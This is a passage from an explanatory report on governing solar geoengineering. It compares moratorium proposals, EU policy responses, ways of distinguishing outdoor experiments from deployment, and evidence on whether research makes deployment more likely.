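No proposal in the table supports deployment now. The proposals disagree most sharply about public money and small experiments. Only the non-use call and the ethics group's opinion give patents much attention, although a company could spend years acquiring them during a deployment moratorium.

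### What would end a moratorium

Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium can be lifted, and the proposals differ widely on how that would happen. The Advisors recommend that the EU reassess the evidence on both research and deployment every five to ten years. Science|Business reported that a review might find the technology more promising, or find its risks so great that governments should ban it permanently. But the recommendations set no standard of proof, so a future Commission would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

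The ethics group set a demanding standard for suspending its moratorium but no fixed interval. Governments could suspend it only if research produced "solid and robust scientific proof" that deployment was feasible, necessary, safe and secure, and if they then collectively decided to go ahead. The UNEP panel warned that it may be impossible to fully know the benefits and risks without an actual deployment, so proof of safety may be impossible to obtain in advance. The ethics group would also give studies of technical feasibility the lowest priority for public funding, although its own standard requires proof of feasibility. In practice, its moratorium could be nearly permanent.

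Under the 2010 CBD decision, the moratorium would end when the science was adequate and a global system of control existed. The decision does not make anyone responsible for judging whether these conditions are met. A government that wanted to go ahead could decide on its own that the science was adequate, though it would be harder to claim that effective global controls existed.

The UNEP panel's view could change because governments failed to cut emissions, even if nothing new were learned about aerosols. This is partly reasonable, since the dangers of using solar geoengineering have to be compared with those of a hotter world. But it also risks mitigation deterrence, because governments that cut emissions too slowly would strengthen the case for deployment, and some might welcome that.

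How often reviews should take place depends partly on how quickly someone could build the technology. The Advisors expected that developing and producing a suitable fleet of aircraft would take decades, which would leave time for several reviews. The UNEP panel's more optimistic estimate was under ten years, in which case a company or government could do most of the work between two reviews held ten years apart.

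Regular reviews also need new evidence. Without funded research between reviews, each would largely repeat the one before, apart from what scientists had learned from volcanic eruptions and ordinary climate science. The Advisors' timetable therefore depends on their recommendation that governments pay for research. The non-use letter avoids this problem because it provides for no review. The moratorium that Duncan McLaren preferred would have needed a review clause.

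### What the EU has done with the advice

European institutions have taken up the Advisors' position on deployment more readily than their position on research. When the opinion came out, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that the technologies showed "some promise" but were "far from mature". Erbach reports that in October 2025 the European Parliament called for an EU-wide moratorium on use and asked the Commission to negotiate a global system based on non-deployment. Parliament also called for better detection of undeclared deployment and asked that any public funding for solar geoengineering research not replace other climate research. Erbach also reports that in January 2026 the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, told Parliament that advancing the technology without clear international governance carried environmental, health and geopolitical risks.

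In April 2026, the governments of the EU member states called for a moratorium on deployment and for close monitoring of geoengineering initiatives, and said this would reinforce existing decisions such as the CBD's. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), which contains this position, is much vaguer about research. It says the EU would "continue to engage in discussions" on international governance, "including research related aspects". The relevant paragraph does not mention permits for outdoor experiments, a moratorium on large ones or a date for review.

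Council conclusions are political statements and do not bind companies or scientists. Erbach's account of EU policy up to May 2026 includes no law that would put a moratorium into effect. In *From moratorium to mandate*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that favours research, nevertheless welcomed the conclusions as a timely signal, citing the money that Stardust was raising to develop patented technology for sale to governments.

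The EU still funds very little of the research that the Advisors wanted. In December 2024, Science|Business found only one solar geoengineering project in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and that project studied how to govern research. Erbach identifies it as Co-CREATE, which held an international forum in May 2026. The European Research Council also supports GENIE, which studies solar geoengineering alongside greenhouse gas removal.

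Disagreement within Europe may help explain the Council's caution. Germany funds no research on solar geoengineering. In October 2025, the French Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on deployment. It also opposed research specifically on the methods, because such research might make the idea seem normal and discourage emission cuts. Britain, which has the largest public research programme, is outside the EU.

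The Advisors' global treaty looks even more distant. In 2024, Switzerland led a proposal at the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but governments could not agree even on that. For a treaty with a permitting process, they would have to agree on who issues the permits, under what conditions, and what happens to countries that ignore them.

### Objections from both sides

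Non-use campaigners welcomed the proposed moratorium but objected to the research exemption. Gupta told Climate Home News that the advice went in the right direction, but that no amount of small-scale research could show the consequences of long-term use across the planet. Hibaa Ismael, a lead negotiator for the African Group at the UN Environment Assembly, urged the EU to work with African and Pacific governments for a global non-use agreement. In EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification*, Indigenous and climate justice groups said the recommendations risked "legitimising and facilitating" solar geoengineering.

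Gupta's point is a serious objection to the idea that small experiments could show that deployment would be safe. It has less force against the Advisors' other reasons for research, such as detecting someone else's deployment or knowing enough to negotiate, because these do not require scientists to predict every effect of several decades of use.

Quaas objected to the campaign's alternative, calling it "a very strange notion to prohibit understanding something". The non-use letter does not propose such a prohibition, though it would end public funding for some of the work he has in mind. Quaas also agreed with an important part of the campaign's case, saying that spraying aerosols into the atmosphere would always be a gamble and that scientists would never be able to predict the outcome.

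Supporters of research mostly wanted Europe to do more of it. Peter Irvine, a geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago, told Science|Business that Europe was lagging and would need to fund research if it hoped to influence the debate. Matthias Honegger of the Centre for Future Generations, writing for SRM360, agreed with most of the recommendations but worried about how the EU would carry them out. He argued that international decisions against using the technology would not be credible without joint monitoring. The same applies to a non-use agreement, whose members would need to know whether others were complying.

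Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher who leads a study of African views on the subject, thought the moratorium might limit outdoor experiments but could still fit with calls for a better understanding of the risks. She wanted the EU to interpret the advice in a way that gave more opportunities to researchers in developing countries. The Advisors' funding recommendation would not achieve this by itself, because European public money could easily go to European laboratories.

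Jeroen Oomen, another founder of the non-use campaign, was "quite pleased" with the moratorium but predicted that the meaning of responsible research would become a "battlefield". He called ARIA's programme "completely irresponsible" because he thought the agency did not understand the political world it was introducing these technologies into. ARIA already works under some of the kinds of restriction the Advisors favour, but Oomen objects to the political effects of having such a programme, so stricter safety conditions on each experiment would not address his objection.

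## Where an experiment becomes deployment

Governments that barred deployment but allowed research would need a boundary between the two. Scale is the obvious criterion. According to the Salata Institute (2024) at Harvard, indoor research is relatively uncontroversial, small outdoor experiments have less support, and large ones meet wide opposition. But there is no agreed way to measure scale. In March 2024, outside experts commented on a draft of the evidence review that SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, produced for the European Commission's advisers. One expert asked for consistent definitions of research and deployment, according to SAPEA's workshop report.

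Regulators could distinguish an experiment from deployment by how much material a project releases and for how long, how much radiative forcing it causes, whether its effects reach beyond the site, or what its purpose is.

### Amount and duration

The UNEP panel described small experiments that would release a kilogram to a tonne of material over minutes to about ten days and cover anything from a few metres to 100 kilometres. It suggested a possible threshold for deployment of a few million tonnes of sulphate a year, injected into the stratosphere for two decades or more. It chose that amount because volcanic eruptions on that scale cool the planet.

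Such limits are easy to write into a permit. Operators know in advance how many tonnes they will load, and inspectors can check the amount. The same limit would apply to a company, a university or an air force.

A single limit by weight is difficult to set because a tonne of one material can do far more than a tonne of another. In 2024, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, puts the amount at less than 100 tons a year, which could still be many times the top of UNEP's range for experiments. Yet independent studies found no harm to health or the environment, and sea salt stays in the air for days, while sulphate in the stratosphere stays for years. Regulators would therefore need separate limits for each material and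 height. They would also have to add up repeated releases, so that nobody could avoid the limits by dividing a large project into many small ones.

Duration is even harder to use, because nobody can observe it on the first day. As the UNEP panel admitted, a very large test and the start of a deployment would look the same. The aircraft, particles and tonnage could be identical. Only the plan to stop would differ, and the operator could change that plan.

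Keith, Duren and MacMartin (2014), in *Field experiments on solar geoengineering*, describe a range of possible tests, most of them proposed at a Harvard workshop. The largest would inject a million tonnes of sulphur a year for ten years to measure the climate's response. Keith and his colleagues accept that such a test might not be meaningfully different from a gradual deployment. But a moratorium that copied UNEP's suggested threshold would allow the test, because it would last ten years instead of twenty. To prohibit it, governments would have to set a much lower limit on the amount of sulphur and apply that limit from the first flight.

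### Two thresholds of radiative forcing

Measuring radiative forcing would allow experiments with different materials to be compared on one scale. Edward Parson and David Keith proposed two thresholds based on forcing in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (*Science*, 2013). Both would use the average forcing over the whole planet and a whole year, which accounts for its strength, the area it covers and how long it lasts. Parson is a legal scholar who later led the reply to the non-use call, and Keith was then a Harvard scientist who wanted to carry out experiments himself.

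A moratorium would apply to interventions above about 0.01 watts per square metre. Scientists would declare that they currently had no scientific reason for interventions this large and would not carry them out. Governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them. Parson and Keith chose this threshold because the global climate's response would be barely detectable at that level. They thought the moratorium should not be permanent, since the world might one day need geoengineering, but should be firm enough to reassure people that small-scale research would not turn into deployment without scrutiny.

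Below about one millionth of a watt per square metre, valuable research could proceed under modest rules. Scientists would announce their plans in a public registry, publish their results in full and obey all environmental, health and safety laws. They would also have to follow the same best-practice rules wherever they worked, so nobody could gain by moving to a country with laxer rules. Funding agencies and regulators could start this system through informal coordination, without a treaty.

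Both figures were illustrations, but they made the proposal unusually concrete. In a talk comparing the proposals of 2013, Parker listed two other groups that wanted an "allowed zone" for research and credited Keith and Parson with suggesting values for it. The ethicist Clive Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, objected that Keith and Parson had presented their plan as a moderate position between two extremes when it was not apparent that such well-developed rival camps existed. Keith was also developing a stratospheric experiment that would fall far below the lower threshold, so he had an interest in the outcome, which the article disclosed.

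A global average can hide strong local effects. One of the workshop's proposals would use a single ship to brighten clouds over 100 square kilometres of ocean, with a local forcing of 5–50 watts per square metre. That is more than the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, but it is close to zero when averaged over the planet. The average also leaves out chemical effects, such as damage to ozone.

No one could measure whether a project had stayed under either threshold. Keith and colleagues note that the sunlight the Earth reflects varies naturally by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year. That is 20 times the upper threshold and 200,000 times the lower one. Regulators would have to use a model to calculate the forcing from the declared amount of material. In practice, they would still need limits on amount and duration, with forcing as the common unit for setting them.

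### What one tonne of sulphur dioxide would do

A rough calculation shows where a typical experiment would fall. Mount Pinatubo released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and a common estimate of its peak forcing is about 3 watts per square metre. If forcing is proportional to the amount released, one tonne would produce:

3 ÷ 15,000,000 = 0.0000002 watts per square metre

Parson and Keith's lower threshold corresponds to a release of about 5 tonnes, and their upper threshold to about 50,000 tonnes. The largest release in UNEP's range of proposed experiments is one tonne, so it could proceed under Parson and Keith's rules.

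Linear scaling gives only a rough estimate. Particles from a small release may reflect more sunlight per tonne, because large injections produce bigger droplets that reflect less efficiently and fall sooner. The height and latitude of the release also affect how long the particles last. Using Pinatubo's peak forcing, on the other hand, overstates the effect, because the thresholds refer to the average over a year, which was lower. But Keith and colleagues' figures for their largest test give nearly the same answer. A million tonnes of sulphur makes two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and they expect releasing that amount each year to produce 0.5 watts per square metre, or 0.00000025 watts per square metre for each tonne. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of four or five for a one-tonne release to exceed the lower threshold.

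The table applies the thresholds to this release and to tests that Keith and colleagues describe. The stratospheric figures for small releases use the Pinatubo scaling. The figures for the cloud tests and the regional test are the peak local forcing multiplied by the shares of the Earth's surface and of the year that each test would cover. The true averages would be lower because these figures use peak forcing.

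| Test | Size | Average forcing, in millionths of a watt per square metre | Under Parson and Keith's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard balloon experiment, as described in 2014 | Less than 1 kg of sulphur | Less than 0.001 | Proceeds |
| One-tonne release | 1 tonne of sulphur dioxide | 0.2 | Proceeds |
| Cloud test from one ship | 100 km², four runs of four weeks | 0.3–3 | Could fall on either side of the lower threshold |
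| Regional stratospheric test | 500 tonnes of sulphur, 1 million km², six months | 200 | No rule |
| Cloud test from several ships | 40,000 km², four runs of four weeks | 1,200–2,400 | No rule |
| Climate response test | 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year for ten years | 500,000 | Moratorium |

The single-ship test shows why a rule has to specify what counts as one experiment. At the strongest local forcing, each four-week run would stay just below the lower threshold, but the four runs together would be three times over it.

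### Effects beyond the site

A government might care less about the average global effect of a neighbour's experiment than about whether the effects reach its own territory. The European Group on Ethics classes any experiment whose effects could extend beyond its site as large-scale deployment, while the Commission's scientific advisers use the risk of significant harm outside the site as their test. Either rule could cover a cloud test near a border if its spray might drift over another country's fishing grounds, even if the test's global forcing were tiny.

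In the stratosphere, the ethics group's version could cover almost any release of particles. Winds would carry even a kilogram of sulphate far from the balloon that released it. If the mere presence of those particles counted as an effect, Harvard's experiment would have been a large-scale deployment. If only measurable effects counted, regulators would again have to decide how large an effect to allow.

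The rule would also favour big countries. Australia could fit a 40,000-square-kilometre cloud test inside its own waters, while Belgium could not, although the effect on the planet would be the same.

The advisers would make funding for small outdoor experiments depend on showing no significant "economic, social, cultural, ecological, geopolitical harm", so the harm need not be physical. Gupta (2025), presenting this advice, pointed out that past decisions about outdoor experiments had already gone far beyond physical harm to consider social and political perceptions. For example, Harvard called off a flight over Sweden in 2021 after Sámi leaders objected strongly, even though the flight was only meant to test the balloon platform. A criterion that includes such objections can stop an experiment of any size. Regulators could not measure whether an experiment met it, so they would need a procedure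 for deciding whose objections count.

### Intent

Some activities look like solar geoengineering only because of their purpose. The UNEP panel called intent the key distinction where climate science and geoengineering experiments overlap, but said it was unclear whose intent should matter or how to determine it. Its example was a programme at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that sends balloons and aircraft to observe the stratosphere, including after volcanic eruptions. The panel classed the flights as climate science even though the results could be relevant to geoengineering. That seems right, but the panel hardly needed to consider intent to reach that conclusion. The flights only take measurements, so a rule about releasing reflective material would not apply to them.

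A rule based on intent is harder to apply to a cloud study that releases particles. In the Eastern Pacific Emitted Aerosol Cloud Experiment, researchers added particles to the air to see how marine clouds responded. Keith and colleagues describe it as an earlier atmospheric experiment, but they include a larger version of it among possible tests of cloud brightening. They add that such tests could reduce a major uncertainty in climate models, how aerosols affect clouds. A team could therefore honestly claim to be studying both cloud brightening and climate, and its funder might care about only one. The rule would permit or forbid the same spray depending on which purpose the team emphasised in its grant application. Keith and colleagues warn scientists against "dual-badging", or obscuring the true intent of an experiment.

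Parson and Keith objected to control by purpose because it would encourage researchers to hide why they were doing something and would restrict experiments with less impact than a single aircraft flight, a fish farm or a sewage outfall. The MIT Technology Review opinion article *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) similarly argues that environmental scientists already disperse substances outdoors for other reasons, as long as the tests meet a reasonable standard of safety. Equipment can also change purpose. Harvard expected to reuse its balloon platform for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering, according to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

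A rule based on intent would catch some releases that every physical measure would miss. SRM360 reports that a British project released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere in the early 2020s. Its team considered this a research experiment, though other researchers questioned its scientific merit. Make Sunsets' releases are also small, but the company sells them as cooling. Neither could detectably affect the climate. A government that wanted to stop the company without stopping small experiments would have to consider purpose or ban the sale of cooling credits, which would be easier to enforce.

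The non-use letter relies on intent more than a deployment moratorium would, because it bans outdoor experiments however small, and only their purpose separates them from ordinary atmospheric science. For very large tests, intent should not matter at all. A decade of heavy injections would affect the monsoon in the same way whether or not the operators called it research. A research label can also protect an activity that governments meant to stop, as it did with whaling under scientific permits.

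### Tests between the thresholds

Parson and Keith deliberately left a gap between their two forcing thresholds, the higher of which is 10,000 times the lower. They thought experiments below the lower threshold and above the higher one needed action most urgently. They also expected experiments in the gap to add little scientific value, so that few people would attempt them even without a moratorium.

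Other researchers soon found reasons to consider such experiments. Participants at the workshop a year later described the regional test in the table, in which about five aircraft would release 500 tonnes of sulphur over an area 1,000 kilometres across. Scientists would observe how the particles mixed, warmed the surrounding air and affected ozone over distances that a balloon experiment could not cover. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) identifies fourteen plausible tests of three methods and sorts them into three groups. Near-phase tests are feasible under current rules, intermediate tests are technically feasible but likely to cross regulatory thresholds, and distant tests would require new international governance. According to the paper, many plausible experiments fall in a grey zone where "scientific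 value is high, but governance remains underdeveloped".

Each proposal would treat the regional test differently. The test is far larger than the small experiments UNEP describes, but still well short of what it describes as deployment. The ethics group would suspend it, because its effects would spread over a million square kilometres. The Commission's advisers would have to decide whether it risked significant harm. The non-use letter would ban it along with every other outdoor experiment. None of these proposals is binding, and supporters of research haven't agreed on a rule.

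The physical risk of this test looks modest, because by the calculation above its average forcing would be about a thousandth of natural year-to-year variation. But it would release more than a million times as much sulphur dioxide as the British balloon did, and it would need a small fleet that could later release more. Treating it as either a one-kilogram experiment or a full deployment would therefore misjudge its risks.

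Some scientists would replace the single boundary with a series of decisions. Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening*, set out six scales of study, defined by area, duration and the change in atmospheric energy. Between the scales are "stage-gates", where physical and social measures inform the decision whether to move to a larger one. This fits the subject better than a division into small and large, but how strict the gates are depends on who controls them. Keith and colleagues think political leaders, not research managers, should decide when field research becomes gradual deployment. They would also rule out even a minimal test of the climate's response until some form of international governance existed.

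The countries that want to run field experiments may end up writing the rules. In *Field Experiments*, the slides for a talk, Smith (2025) predicts that such experiments will prompt the first international governance of stratospheric injection. Smith expects them to need state sponsors, which other countries would find hard to deter, and thinks a new planning body might form around those states. Membership could be wide, but the countries with programmes would have designed the body before the others joined.

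### Why harmless experiments might still need rules

Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, argue for rules that apply to everyone and are in place before anyone proposes an experiment. They had served on the independent committee that Harvard set up in 2019 to oversee its balloon project, SCoPEx, which the university cancelled in March 2024. One argument against such rules is that a one-kilogram release may do less to the atmosphere than a plane flight, so regulators might reasonably leave it alone.

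The committee's framework provided for financial, scientific and legal reviews and for public engagement, but the engagement never took place. The project was already several years old when the committee began, so its members could not influence the early choices. A former chair wrote in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024) that outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought, or even accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment. The committee and the scientists also struggled to agree on which of them should consult the public.

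In Alameda, the organisers had checked that they were complying with the law but had consulted nobody beforehand. Local officials and residents learned the full scope of the experiment only after it had begun, and the city council stopped it. Talati argues that small experiments attract such conflict because people see them as raising larger questions about who would control the technology and for what purpose. A finding that the spray is safe does not answer those questions.

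Secrecy is another concern. After the Swedish cancellation, one of the lead scientists said that if the team tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". The former chair feared that other researchers would also become less open unless they had a predictable process to follow. But the MIT Technology Review article argues that burdensome regulation would discourage responsible researchers while others carried on in secret. Parson and Keith tried to avoid this by keeping the requirements for small experiments light, though they accepted that the public has a legitimate interest in any outdoor work that helps develop "a capacity for planetary manipulation".

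Jinnah and colleagues want stronger oversight. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Jinnah teaches, they recommend that a public body with power to enforce its decisions lead, advised by a board drawn from many interested groups. The UN Environment Assembly could lead internationally. Universities and funders would set and enforce common standards, and privately funded projects would have to pass rigorous scientific review. Researchers would then know the requirements before choosing a site, instead of negotiating with a new committee each time.

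Such a system would not guarantee that harmless experiments went ahead. SCoPEx had far more oversight than the Alameda project, but both were cancelled. The former chair thought both were well designed, yet fully respected the decision of Alameda's leaders to stop the project there. Governments that adopted a lower threshold would have to decide whether projects below it need only register and publish their results, or whether local communities could still refuse them.

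## Whether research makes deployment more likely

People who object to a harmless experiment often worry about what would follow it. If research on solar geoengineering tends to lead to deployment, a ban on deployment alone may take effect too late, once the equipment exists and powerful people want to use it. If research usually stops when the results are bad, governments risk much less by allowing it.

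According to Andow's *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (2023), the IPCC reported "low agreement" in 2022 on whether research would create a slippery slope towards deployment or whether governments could regulate it effectively later.

### The argument from lock-in

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2019), the political theorist McKinnon described four feedbacks that could lock in solar geoengineering. A research programme is expensive to start, so once one has money and results, rival programmes struggle to get funding. Its scientists also keep improving their methods, which makes untried alternatives look worse. People get used to the programme, and children who grew up under a whitened sky might not miss a blue one. Finally, each country has more reason to speed up its own programme when others have one, as in the nuclear arms race.

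These feedbacks could lead the world to commit to one method when a less dangerous one was available, or to commit to deploying some method at all. McKinnon's case for the second result depends on the point that, beyond a certain stage, the only way to test a method is to use it on the whole planet. Any programme that ran to completion would therefore include a deployment. But a programme can stop before that stage, so the argument still needs a reason to think that this one would not.

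McKinnon treats the likelihood of lock-in as a question for evidence. The moral argument uses a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should take precautions, even without exact probabilities, when the possible loss is massive and the conditions for a well-understood mechanism that could cause it are building up. Here the loss would be termination shock, and lock-in would be a large part of the mechanism. On this argument, a generation that took the risk carelessly would wrong its descendants even if no harm followed, just as a drunk driver does wrong even when nobody is hurt.

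McKinnon explicitly does not support a moratorium on research, but wants every programme, even modelling and laboratory work, to operate under rules that would let an overseer slow it or shut it down if signs of lock-in appeared. This conflicts with Parson and Keith's proposal, which would let experiments below a certain size go ahead with little more than registration and publication.

### Points at which research can stop

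Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, replies that the slippery slope argument needs two doubtful premises: that research will lead to deployment, and that the reasons against ever deploying are decisive, not merely serious. Callies thinks those reasons are decisive today but doubts that anyone can know they will be in all future circumstances, and adds that more research may be the only way to find out.

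Callies disputes the first premise by separating research from development, and development from use. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and regulators reject some of the others as unsafe. South Africa took a couple of decades to build a working nuclear bomb, then dismantled its arsenal despite the money already spent.

These examples show that deployment is not inevitable, but they give little idea of how likely it is. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator, and Callies acknowledges that solar geoengineering had none. South Africa is also unusual, since most countries that built nuclear weapons have kept them. Callies therefore proposes ways to make stopping easier. A regulator could require approval, perhaps unanimous, before a project moved from the laboratory to field trials or from field trials to low-level deployment. A "red team" of scientists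 could look for flaws in the work of a "blue team" trying to make the technology succeed. The public could have a formal role in decisions.

Andow answers that the worry was never really about inevitability, and is better stated as a concern that research might create institutions that go ahead with deployment without giving enough weight to moral objections or bad results. Deployment could then happen when it should not, even if it was far from certain at the start. Andow does not claim that this threat is credible, only that people should investigate whether it is.

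Tang (2023) lists five mechanisms by which research could make deployment more likely: falling costs combined with reluctance to waste past spending, normalisation, changes in who holds power, hype, and incremental development. Tang thinks all five are possible but none is guaranteed. Most of what critics fear falls under four routes: growing capability, the influence of researchers and funders, normalisation in policy forecasts, and mitigation deterrence.

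### Falling cost and growing capability

On the capability route, engineers develop working sprayers, particles or aircraft, which makes deployment cheaper and its results easier to predict. A government that wanted to cool the planet but lacked the means could then copy, buy or hire what it needed, and decide to use it. Evidence for this route would be prototypes that could be scaled up, falling cost estimates based on real tests, and engineers moving from research projects to organisations that intend to deploy.

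Several governments could already afford to deploy solar geoengineering, so cost is less of an obstacle than their lack of aircraft and practical experience. Most research provides neither, though a better simulation of the monsoon, for example, could help an operator decide where to inject sulphur.

Some projects do build equipment. One British team funded by ARIA wants to build energy-efficient seawater sprayers that produce enough particles of the right size to brighten clouds. According to SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments*, the team will begin in a cloud chamber in Manchester and spray outdoors only if it gets approval. An efficient nozzle would be useful to anyone who later wanted to brighten clouds on a large scale, whatever the team intended.

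Research could also make deployment less likely, because a test might show that particles clump together or that sprayers do not brighten clouds. Nobody can say in advance whether encouraging or discouraging results will be more common. McKinnon adds that a successfully tested technology could be more dangerous than an untested one in the hands of a ruthless government, because it would be more likely to work.

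### Researchers and funders

Researchers who need further grants have a reason to argue for larger programmes. Over time they become the experts whom officials consult, and some may come to favour deployment because their careers depend on it. The legal scholar Albert Lin, whom Andow quotes, warned that even basic and safe research creates a "scientific lobbying constituency". Funding alone would not prove this, but the evidence would be better if programmes continued despite bad results, or if funded researchers moved from asking for more studies to asking for deployment.

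Funding for solar geoengineering work has grown. SRM360's *SRM Funding Overview*, the source of UNEP's funding estimate, gives 34.9 million US dollars for 2010–2014 and 112.1 million for 2020–2024. The newer edition, *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), reports a much steeper rise, from 19.1 million in 2011–2015 to 214 million in 2021–2025. The growth rates are not comparable because the editions cover different years and SRM360 updated its data in between.

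These totals include more than research. About 75 million of the latest figure is investment in one company, Stardust, and without it funding would have grown about sevenfold instead of elevenfold. Research received 51 per cent of all funding up to 2025, and non-profit organisations that raise awareness or campaign received 21 per cent. SRM360's own board includes senior staff from two of the organisations it tracks.

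Public funding seems to have fluctuated rather than gained steady momentum. Government money surged in 2012 and had fallen almost to nothing by 2017, before recovering to about 9.5 million dollars a year in the early 2020s. The United States government has committed less than 400,000 dollars from 2026 onwards, and SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* found no new support for cloud brightening from Australia's reef programme. Britain now accounts for 94 per cent of the government money committed for the coming years, so a single change in British policy could end most of it.

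Private support may be harder to reverse. Philanthropists have promised about two-thirds of the 154 million dollars committed from 2026 onwards. The University of Chicago plans ten permanent faculty posts for a centre that studies solar geoengineering and other climate interventions. Reflective, the organisation behind the 45-step research roadmap, increased its funding from 1.8 million dollars in 2024 to 7.6 million in 2026 and wants to "radically accelerate" research. In November 2026, Heatmap reported that researchers, advocates and funders had met privately in Iceland to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. Research clearly has an organised constituency, but it is less clear whether that constituency will come to support deployment, because a scientist can want more studies for years without wanting anyone to use the technology.

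### ARIA's trials in 2026

ARIA's five outdoor experiments offer some evidence on whether research gathers momentum, and they have moved slowly. By late 2025 the Arctic team had completed one year of ice-thickening tests and was planning another series from January to summer 2026. The Great Barrier Reef team can build on its earlier work there. According to ARIA, the other three teams are still designing their experiments and looking for possible sites, and none has a confirmed location in Britain.

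Before experimenting outdoors, these teams must complete a five-phase process that includes consulting residents near the site. ARIA also set up an oversight committee in late 2024. ARIA's *Response to Oversight Committee* (2025) describes the committee's task as giving independent advice and recommendations, and shows it doing so on the planned 2026 ice tests. These are real opportunities to stop, but the committee advises the agency that pays for the experiments, so it is a weaker check than the outside regulator Callies has in mind or the shutdown powers McKinnon wants.

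### Harvard's cancelled experiment

SCoPEx, Harvard's balloon project, is the best-known case in which research stopped early. Its scientists wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of calcium carbonate and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. In 2019, McKinnon described a prominent Harvard field experiment as due within a year or two.

The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined environmental groups in objecting to a test flight planned for 2021 over Sweden. They argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop and that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended that the team consult the public in Sweden before any flight. The balloon never flew, and Harvard later ended the project.

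No law forbade the flight, but public opposition was enough to stop a well-funded project at a famous university before it released any material. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that research cannot be stopped once it has begun. However, the opponents objected to the technology itself and to how the scientists had planned the flight, not to bad scientific results. The case therefore shows that outsiders can block an experiment, but it doesn't show that scientists or funders will give up a method when the evidence is unfavorable.

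The people involved also kept working after opponents ended the experiment, and the field grew. David Keith, who had led Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, now runs the new centre at Chicago, which reported 2.5 million dollars in funding for 2025 and expects another 14.6 million over three years. A military programme would probably have been harder to stop, because it would not have needed the goodwill of a Swedish launch company or of local communities.

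Bellamy and Healey, in *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*, had expected researchers to face such difficulties. They asked sixteen experts, most of them British, to imagine the next twenty years for four technologies, including stratospheric injection and cloud brightening. The experts foresaw so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey thought governments should worry more about encouraging research responsibly than about restraining it. The paper lists useful obstacles, but it is a weak forecast because it relies on a one-day workshop and was published in 2018, before commercial investors had arrived and before ARIA existed.

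### Normalisation in policy forecasts

Deployment could also become more likely without any lobbying. Scientists would simulate a future in which solar geoengineering limits warming. Official assessments would then include it among the options, and governments would plan for the temperatures projected in those simulations. After some years, deploying it would seem like carrying out an existing plan. UNEP cites a concern raised by Jeroen Oomen, the non-use campaigner who called ARIA's programme irresponsible, that even preliminary exploration may create momentum towards deployment.

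Climate policy may be especially open to this. Governments already discuss the climate largely through models, global temperature targets and tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a technology that lowers the temperature by a chosen amount fits easily into that approach. It also seems to let rich countries keep their present way of life. Critics add that expert reports can shift the debate from whether anyone should use the technology to how institutions should manage it, before any government has decided the first question.

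People who argue that research makes deployment more likely usually cite carbon dioxide removal, which many once considered an unrealistic form of geoengineering. After the Paris Agreement, modellers relied on it heavily to show how the world could meet its targets, and it became a normal part of climate plans. But Bellamy and Healey's experts noted that burning plant material for energy and storing the carbon, though influential in the IPCC's pathways, had little political lobbying behind it and relatively little research money. Nobody had fully demonstrated it as a single system. Models can therefore make a technology seem normal without getting anyone to build it. The more immediate danger is that governments will count on cooling that never happens.

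The clearest sign of normalisation would be an official emissions pathway or national climate plan that relied on solar geoengineering. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming assessed no pathways that included it. Norms have also discouraged research. In the 1990s many climate scientists avoided the subject because they feared it would distract from cutting emissions, and working on it could damage a career. The non-use campaign hopes to restore something like that taboo.

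Science may also have less influence on the decision than this route assumes. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy specialists played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric injection. None of the three groups agreed on a system of control. National rivalry drove the talks more than concern about the climate, and the players often ignored the scientists in the room. Some players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Role-play cannot predict what real governments would do, but it illustrates Andow's concern that a decision might not respond to evidence and shows how states could use a research exemption as an excuse.

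### Mitigation deterrence

Mitigation deterrence leads to deployment indirectly. If news of promising research weakens emission cuts, the planet warms more, which makes deployment look more necessary. To show this was happening, researchers would have to find cases where solar geoengineering led someone to weaken emission cuts, and rule out the many other reasons for weak climate policy.

Psychologists and economists have tested how ordinary people respond to learning about solar geoengineering. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, ran an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. They told only some participants about stratospheric aerosol injection, then let all of them give up money to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about the technology offset more, apparently because they saw it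 as a threat.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested 2,284 people in the United States. One group read about solar geoengineering, a second about climate change in general and a third about an unrelated subject. They compared the groups' donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. They found no significant effect, and a further test gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter.

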